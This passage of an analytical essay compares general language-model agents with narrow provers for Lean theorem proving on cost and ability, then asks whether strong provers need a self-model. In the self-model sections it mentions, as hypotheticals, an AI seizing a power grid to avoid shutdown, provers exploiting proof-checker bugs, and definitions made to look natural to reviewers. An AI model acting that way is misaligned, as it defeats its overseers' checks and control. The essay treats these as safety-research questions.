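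The program around a general model also affects the price. Hilbert solved about as many Putnam problems in one run as the minimal agent, but used about 1,880 million tokens per problem, compared with the minimal agent's 4.2 million. Both rely on general models, so shared training costs can't explain that difference. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, cut costs by 28.9% without losing performance. Their program estimates whether another attempt at a lemma is worth its price, and starts again with a new plan if it isn't. Many researchers now set a spending limit. The agent in *OEIS Open* (2026), for example, normally gets $50 per conjecture, or $200 on a smaller set.

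### Advantages unrelated to reasoning

Lean and Mathlib change often, and a prover tuned on one version may make mistakes on the next. Its makers then have to retrain it, so F increases. Requena and colleagues point out that their agent works with different versions because it needs no training on Lean.

General models can also have outdated knowledge. Gemini, for example, tried to load missing parts of Mathlib. Moalla and colleagues prevented this mistake by giving the model a file that already loads all of Mathlib. With the same Gemini 3 Flash model and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while the minimal agent solved 18, though other improvements to the program also contributed. In the cost model, a little more spending on S took the place of retraining. A specialised prover might have gained from the same program.

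General models can also use tools that companies built for other customers. Claude Code, a product for programmers, can already edit files, run a compiler and respond to errors. Lean is a programming language, so money spent on coding agents also helps with formal proofs. *Numina-Lean-Agent* uses Claude Code and only had to add tools specific to Lean, such as one that tries several tactics at once.

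Such additions can increase the number of problems solved even when the model is unchanged. On FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in ordinary Claude Code. It solved 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself, which also makes the model continue after a rejected proof.

The ability to read ordinary mathematical writing is useful whether or not it improves reasoning. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) was given the source text of two research papers and a list of their seven main theorems, and it proved all seven in Lean. A solver trained only on formal proofs could not have read the papers. But language skills were not enough. Aristotle, which also reasons informally, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

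Investment in general models gives mathematicians better provers at no extra development cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 needed a spending limit of $25 per problem to solve 66 of 100 research problems with known solutions. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved the same number with a limit below $9. The team behind a narrow solver would have to pay for a comparable improvement itself. It would also have to hire people who could instead work on general models, where a success is useful to far more customers.

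### The reasons developers give

At the 2025 olympiad, DeepMind used a version of Gemini instead of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, and its score rose to 35 points from 28 the year before. OpenAI's general-purpose model also scored 35, though former medallists, not the olympiad, marked its work. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI's model kept to the contest's time limits, unlike AlphaProof in 2024. The general models wrote in ordinary language, so experts no longer had to translate the problems into Lean.

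Published explanations for the wider shift emphasize ability at least as much as cost. Chaudhuri and colleagues say they chose their most complex agent for the Erdős problems because simple ones were still weak on competition tests when they planned the work. They were surprised by how well the basic agent did, which they credit to better language models and Lean's feedback. They expect the complex agent's remaining advantage to shrink.

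Requena and colleagues give a similar history. General models used to write Lean poorly and often needed tuning, but recent models have closed much of that gap. They also point to practical problems with specialised systems, which are complicated, often need a lot of infrastructure, and may soon fall behind new versions of Lean. Moalla and colleagues add that newer models seem to learn the strategies that earlier developers had to build into a program by hand.

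All three teams build agents around general models, so they have some stake in this account. But developers would have had little reason to switch if general models had been cheap but unable to write valid proofs.

### What cost cannot explain

Shared costs can't explain the gains from pretraining in controlled comparisons. In the GPT-f experiment, for instance, the pretrained networks did better even though they took more computing to train and so cost more. The extra computing may have helped them.

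Cost also doesn't explain why general models with tools overtook specialised provers such as Goedel-Prover-V2. Most of those provers started from general models that their makers could download for free, so they had the same cost advantage and added only the fixed cost of tuning. On FATE-X, h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 problems with a limit of about $14 per problem, while the specialised prover Leanstral 1.5 had solved 34. The two systems differ in their underlying models and budgets, but both benefited from general pretraining that other uses had helped pay for.

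AlphaProof solved none of the nine Erdős problems by itself, even though DeepMind had already paid for its training and running it cost little compared with the agents. This suggests a difference in ability as well as cost. Two smaller Gemini models also solved none in the basic agent, so being general and cheap was not enough. AlphaProof was trained mainly on competition problems, and a narrow solver trained on research problems might have done better.

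Cost helps explain why narrow solvers have survived in geometry, where machine-generated problems keep F low and the solvers need little computing power to run. But the scarcity explanation predicts the same success, so geometry can't show which explanation is right.

Cost may also be why nobody has tested a large from-scratch solver against general models across mathematics. Judging by AlphaProof, such a solver would cost millions of dollars to train and would probably lose money even if it worked.

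## Does strong mathematical reasoning need a model of the reasoner?

Most of the systems that proved new theorems in 2026 ran on general models, which were trained on a great deal of text about AI. This doesn't show that the text about AI helped them prove theorems, since it may simply have been included along with the text they learned mathematics from.

### Four meanings of "self-model"

The term *self-model* can refer to at least four things, which a prover might have in any combination:

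- *Identity*: the system represents that it is an AI system, perhaps a particular one made by a particular company.
- *Situation*: it represents what is happening to it now, for instance that it is taking a test with a 25-minute limit.
- *Success estimates*: it predicts how likely it is to prove a goal, or how much work the proof will take.
- *Revision*: it checks its earlier reasoning, finds mistakes and replaces the faulty parts.

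In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the AI researcher uses "situational awareness" to cover both a model's knowledge of its own identity and its awareness of its environment, including the interfaces it is connected to. A self-ignorant prover would lack both, but it could still estimate its chances and revise its work.

Proving a theorem doesn't seem to require a sense of identity. A theorem has the same proofs no matter who is looking for them, and Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. AlphaGeometry did well at olympiad geometry with a language model that had never read a description of AI. However, there is no comparable evidence at research level, where no solver trained from scratch has been seriously tested across many subjects.

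Information about its situation could help a prover a little. For example, a problem from an olympiad probably has a fairly short solution that uses elementary methods. But a label naming the problem's source would provide that information without describing the prover, and a time limit can likewise be given as a number in the input.

Estimating the chance of success and revising failed attempts are much more plausible requirements for strong mathematical reasoning. The best next step in a proof depends on what the prover can do afterwards. For example, splitting a goal into two lemmas helps only if the prover can prove both. Revision matters because long proofs rarely work the first time. The question is therefore whether a system can do both without any representation of its identity or situation.

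### A world-model with no concept of "me"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a self-ignorant system in July 2019 in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Byrnes's oracle would learn by predicting hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. It would thereby build a *world-model*, a representation of how the world works, with no concept of "me".

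Such a system could have a lot of information about AI. Byrnes imagined it running on a supercomputer in Mexico and learning from news stories that an AI project was using that computer. It would not infer that it was the project, because nothing in its world-model would be marked as itself. Byrnes compared this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. Similarly, he thought no amount of third-person information can produce a first-person perspective.

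To find a cure for cancer, people would have the system search its world-model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. They would then take the cure from that scenario and try it themselves. In a mathematical version, people might ask for the most likely text of a paper that proves a given theorem, then check the proof with Lean.

Byrnes claimed that such a system would be competitive with any other type of AI, including at inventing new technology. The two main disadvantages, in his view, were that a person would have to act on the oracle's answers and that the oracle could not use reinforcement learning, because a system trained that way has a special concept of its own actions. He doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary, because the language model GPT-2 had achieved a lot by predicting text and he believed the human brain learns mainly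 by prediction.

Needing a person is a small drawback for a prover, since someone can read the proof. The other disadvantage now looks more serious than Byrnes expected, because nearly every strong prover since 2022 has learned from its own attempts as well as from text.

The main objection in the comments was that "we have no idea how to" build a self-unaware oracle, though the commenter accepted that one would probably be safe. The commenter wrote that Byrnes's own examples, which included a future descendant of GPT-2 and a predictor modelled on the brain's neocortex, would not achieve self-unawareness. The commenter thought both could develop self-models, because a system that predicts the world often does better if it represents itself as something that affects the world. The brain-like predictor also sounded to the commenter like a description of humans, who are self-aware. Nor did the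 commenter see a way to tell in advance whether a given system would be self-unaware.

Byrnes replied that he wanted to keep out one kind of belief, such as "I am a predictive world-model, probably running on some hardware somewhere." He imagined a known algorithm searching a vast set of possible models for the one that best predicts the internet. He thought that if people did this right, the best model might not represent its own workings or connect them with the world it was predicting.

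That reply expresses a hope without giving a method for achieving it, as Byrnes more or less acknowledged. He described the proposal as brainstorming and agreed that his definitions were not quite right. He also withdrew his claim about one example, an idealised computer that considers every possible predictive program, because the program it chose might be self-aware.

Byrnes changed his mind about the importance of self-unawareness within weeks. In August 2019, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he called it "entirely unnecessary". He now thought an oracle trained only to predict a fixed set of data could be safe without it, if people followed certain rules when using the oracle. This training corrects predictions after the fact, so he argued that it would not push the system to plan ahead and arrange for data that is easier to predict. He later became less confident in that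 argument and eventually lost his enthusiasm for the whole approach.

In the August post, Byrnes also suspected that making a system self-unaware, by removing information about its own workings, would make it harder to build a good world-model, because it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something.

### Why a prover is an easier case

Byrnes wanted a system that knew about everything except itself. A prover that knows nothing about the world is much easier to build, and researchers have built several. Byrnes's harder system is necessary only if strong proving requires general knowledge.

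The commenter's argument for self-models is also much weaker in mathematics, because a prover's work can't change whether a statement is true. An economic forecaster may need to account for its own influence to be accurate, since a published prediction about the economy can change the economy.

Later in the comments on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes drew a distinction that fits provers well. A running program exists both in what he called "Algorithm Land", as variables and functions, and in the real world, as transistors switching on and off. A chess program plans ahead, but without a world-model it can plan only in Algorithm Land. Physically, even an ingenious chess move is just more transistors switching. Byrnes thought this kind of planning posed little danger. His examples of dangerous planning, such as seizing a power grid to avoid being turned off, all depend on reasoning about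 causes in the real world.

A prover trained from scratch by reinforcement learning is like the chess program. Its actions are tactics, and it learns only what new goals they produce and whether proofs succeed. It would count as self-aware under Byrnes's first definition because it is a reinforcement learning agent with its own actions. The later distinction seems more useful for provers because it depends on what the system can plan about.

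Another commenter doubted that a system is safe just because it lacks self-knowledge, since evolution has no self-awareness yet produces organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources. Byrnes replied that bacteria stumble on useful changes, which then spread, whereas people can foresee a good outcome and aim for it. He admitted that the bacterial kind of optimisation can also go wrong, but thought it much easier to control. Developers keep the versions of a prover that prove the most theorems, so this selection should mostly favour skill at proving. It could also favour exploiting a bug in the proof checker, which a prover could learn without any concept of itself.

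In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that do not model humans. One of their concerns was that human judgement is a weaker check on a system that models humans, because its answers may be convincing for reasons other than being right. Lean removes most of this concern for proofs. The concern remains for definitions and theorem statements because people still have to read and approve them, as with the AI-written ones behind the classification of finite simple groups. A prover that had never learned anything about people would not know how to make a bad definition look natural to them, though it could still do so by accident.

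Other researchers have tried to make a system safe by design without keeping it ignorant. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would produce theories to explain data and estimate the probability that a claim is true, without pursuing goals in the world. They wanted it to have no built-in situational awareness, but its theories could cover people and AI systems like any other subject, so it would not be a self-ignorant prover in the strict sense. It is closer to Byrnes's original oracle, which also knew about AI in the third person. Both were only proposals, so neither shows how well such a system would prove theorems.

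### Estimating success without a self

AlphaProof shows how little a success estimate requires. Its network reads only the current state in Lean, printed as text. Suppose the task is to prove that there is always a prime number larger than n:

```
What the network reads:   n : ℕ
                          ⊢ ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p
A useful tactic:          let p := minFac (n! + 1)
```

The symbol ⊢ marks the goal. The tactic takes the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, which is the key idea of Euclid's proof. Hubert and colleagues use this tactic to illustrate how AlphaProof works. The input contains no information about AlphaProof, the chips it runs on, or DeepMind.

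The network's estimate of the remaining work is a single number, called the value. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, so the value is minus the estimated number of tactics remaining. After a split, only the longest branch counts:

```
After the split:       goal A needs 3 more tactics, goal B needs 7
Value after split:     −7
Value before split:    −1 − 7 = −8
```

A mathematician might make the same kind of estimate by thinking, "I could finish this one quickly, but that one would take me all week."

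The value partly reflects AlphaProof's own ability, since most of the proofs the network learns from are AlphaProof's. A goal that a better prover could finish in three tactics might get a value of −10. But the network doesn't need to represent which prover its estimates apply to. It first learned from human-written proofs in Mathlib, so its early estimates described how many tactics people had used. Reinforcement learning gradually turned these into estimates of how many AlphaProof would use. The value's role in the program stayed the same, and the network needed no signal that the meaning had changed.

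AlphaProof's network also doesn't control how long it works. In training, the scheduling program assigns problems and computing budgets. During a search, another part of the system tries more tactics along the most important branches. A developer could give the network the remaining budget as an input, and it could learn to take more risks when the budget was low. The remaining budget would still be a fact about the task, like the time left on the clock in a chess game.

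A system that can choose between provers needs a slightly richer estimate. In DeepMind's work on Erdős problems, Gemini could prove a step itself or send it to AlphaProof, and a good choice depends on what each can do. A system could still make this choice with two estimates, one for each prover, without marking either as "me". It would then compare itself with a tool the same way it compares two tools. That two estimates would be enough is an inference. Gemini's training data includes text about AI systems, and its choices may well draw on that text.

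### Notes, budgets and failed attempts

The agents of 2026 are a harder test because they handle much longer tasks than a single search. They keep notes, track failed attempts, divide up budgets and decide when to start again. Ordinary programs around the language model do much of this work. In the system by Rögnvaldsson and colleagues, for example, a program decides whether to retry a lemma.

The notes themselves need not mention the agent. In the minimal agent by Requena and colleagues, a useful note on some failed attempts might be:

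```
Induction on n fails: the hypothesis is too weak.
The lemma is false for n = 0, so assume n > 0.
The simplifier runs out of time on the third goal.
```

Every line of the notes is about the proof or Lean. They would be just as useful to another prover or a person taking over the work.

Revision doesn't require a model of the reasoner either. A prover can use Lean's error message to repair a proof, whoever wrote the faulty line. The models that reviewed informal solutions for Numina-Lean-Agent and those that proposed splits for LEAP could work without information about whether the text came from a person, another model or a copy of themselves. On problem A5 of Putnam 2025, handing a lemma to a separate agent without the record of earlier work even helped the Numina team.

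Formal proof also weakens Byrnes's worry that a system needs to know how it came to believe something. The reason for believing a lemma is its proof, which Lean can store and recheck. The prover doesn't have to remember finding the proof or how it did so. A system that writes ten pages of informal mathematics has no such record, so it has to judge which of its own claims are reliable. It may then help to know that it tends to make particular mistakes, such as skipping a boundary case.

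Even when a model has to compensate for its own weaknesses, a habit may be enough. Claude and Gemini, for example, sometimes misremember the names of theorems in Mathlib. A person with the same weakness might think "my memory for names is poor, so I should look this up." A network could learn through reinforcement to search before using a name, without representing the weakness. Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from a small number of examples to look up theorems, though no one has shown what it represented while doing so.

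The strongest case that mathematical reasoning needs a model of the reasoner comes from research that lasts months. A mathematician has to decide which problem to attempt, when to learn a new subject and when to ask for help. These choices depend on the mathematician's strengths in areas where they have no track record yet. A system that could describe itself might predict its performance in a new field from what it has read about the results of similar systems. A prover without a model of itself would have to try some problems first and learn from the results. That would take time, but proof attempts are short compared with a human career, so the handicap could be small.

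A strong prover might still develop a self-model, because training tends to find useful things even when they aren't necessary. If a prover practised for years with different tools, budgets and versions of itself, it might learn to represent what those situations have in common, which is the prover itself. A solver trained from scratch could build this representation only from what its training data contains, such as goals, tactics, time limits and success rates. The result would probably not look much like a general model's representation of itself as a product of an AI company.

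To test whether general models use their identity in proofs, researchers could find the internal signals that a model uses when it answers questions about itself, suppress them, and measure how many theorems it still proves. If the number hardly changed, that would suggest identity plays little part in the proofs. If the number fell, the researchers would still have to check that suppressing the signals had not damaged some other ability.

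### How ignorant could a strong prover be?

Several compromises are possible between a general model and a solver trained from scratch. The table shows what each could learn from its training data, as inferred from the contents of that data rather than measured in trained networks.

| Design | People | Computers | AI language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow prover fed problems by a general model | Traces in the choice of problems | Only as mathematical objects | Almost nothing |
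| General model trained on text up to 1913 | A great deal | Mechanical calculators | Nothing |
| General model trained on text filtered of AI | A great deal | A great deal | Whatever the filter missed |
| Domain-pretrained prover | Some | A great deal | A fair amount |

Of these systems, a *domain-pretrained prover* such as AlphaProof could learn the most about neural networks and automated provers, because the code and papers in its training data may discuss them. It would learn much less about daily life and its makers than a general model would. It also works only on Lean states, so nothing in its task prompts it to connect what it has learned with itself, although its training data does contain material for an identity.

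Developers could make a model know less about how it works by removing code and papers about machine learning from its pretraining text. This would probably weaken its mathematical reasoning only slightly, since AlphaProof evidently worked without any Lean code in its pretraining text, and Lean code is much closer to its task than code for training language models.

Filtering general text is harder because AI comes up in many places. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that filtering can work for a narrower subject. The researchers trained networks of 6.9 billion weights after removing documents related to biological weapons. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. However, they could still use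 the dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

This last finding makes it harder to keep a prover ignorant of itself, because a filtered model could learn that it is an AI system from a single sentence in its instructions. Developers would have to write the instructions as plain mathematical tasks and keep the same information out of tool messages, file names and examples. Most specialised provers now also rely on training data written by other AI models. Developers would have to check this data too, because a general model's worked solutions may contain its typical phrasing and occasionally a remark about being an AI.

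Filtering text about AI does seem to affect a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size with different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions that put the model in the position of an AI. Neither this experiment nor *Deep Ignorance* shows whether a model trained without text about AI would prove fewer theorems.

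Filtered data can also still contain clues. One commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* had worked at a company that removed personal details from advertising data. The cleaned data met the legal standard, but the company later found it could still narrow any customer's identity to about three people. Text with mentions of AI removed would still describe computers, statistics, data centres and the companies that own them. A strong reasoner might work out from these that a machine could be trained to predict text. Concluding that it was such a machine would take a further step, and Byrnes's comparison with Hume suggests that facts about the world alone would not be enough for that. Byrnes wanted to prevent this step through the design of the software instead of by cleaning the data, but he left open how to do so.

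A stricter filter would remove more of these clues, but also more mathematics. The theory of computation began with Alan Turing's description of an abstract machine, and modern work on algorithms, logic and cryptography depends on that theory. A prover trained without this material could still learn the formal definitions from Mathlib, but it would have no informal explanations of them.

Training on old text avoids having to find every mention of AI, because the text predates modern AI. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues (2025) describe Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights each. They trained the models from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. The training text for the 1913 model can't mention language models or the companies that make them.

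It could still have read about thinking machines. Ada Lovelace speculated in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine might compose music. William Stanley Jevons built a machine in the 1860s that drew logical conclusions, and Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) has a chapter on machines that might evolve consciousness. The 1946 cut-off allows much more, including news of early electronic computers, Turing's 1936 paper and the first mathematical model of a neural network.

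The main disadvantage of training a model only on text up to 1913 would be the lack of code and modern mathematics. The text could include Euclid, Gauss and David Hilbert's 1900 list of problems, but not category theory, which dates from the 1940s, or computer programs. The model would have to learn Lean from Mathlib and practice. GPT-f's gain from ordinary web text offers some hope that this could work, but that text also contained modern mathematics and programs, so the gain from old text would probably be smaller. A fairly cheap test would be to give a historical model and a network with random weights the same training in Lean and compare how many theorems they prove.

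A *narrow prover fed problems by a general model* would have the least information about itself of all these systems, if it started from random weights and trained on Lean statements without comments or revealing names. Mathlib includes definitions of Turing machines, so the prover might prove theorems about what every program can and can't compute. Those theorems would apply to the prover too, but nothing in its training would indicate that.

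Some information would still get through. The choice of problems would reflect what people find interesting, and the prover might pick up the translator's typical mistakes. Timing could also reveal something about the hardware, a side channel Byrnes warned about. If Lean stops a tactic after a fixed time, for example, a prover can learn which tactics are too slow for its machine. It would have no reason to describe this pattern as a fact about a machine, and developers could remove most of the timing information by counting computation steps instead of seconds.

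This prover would lose the most ability. It could not read a paper, plan in words or understand an informal hint. The general model could make up for part of this by finding the relevant literature, proposing lemmas and writing easier variants for practice. But the more of this work the general model did, the less the system's success would depend on the prover. The general model would also keep everything it had read about people and AI, so the system as a whole would not be self-ignorant even if the prover was.
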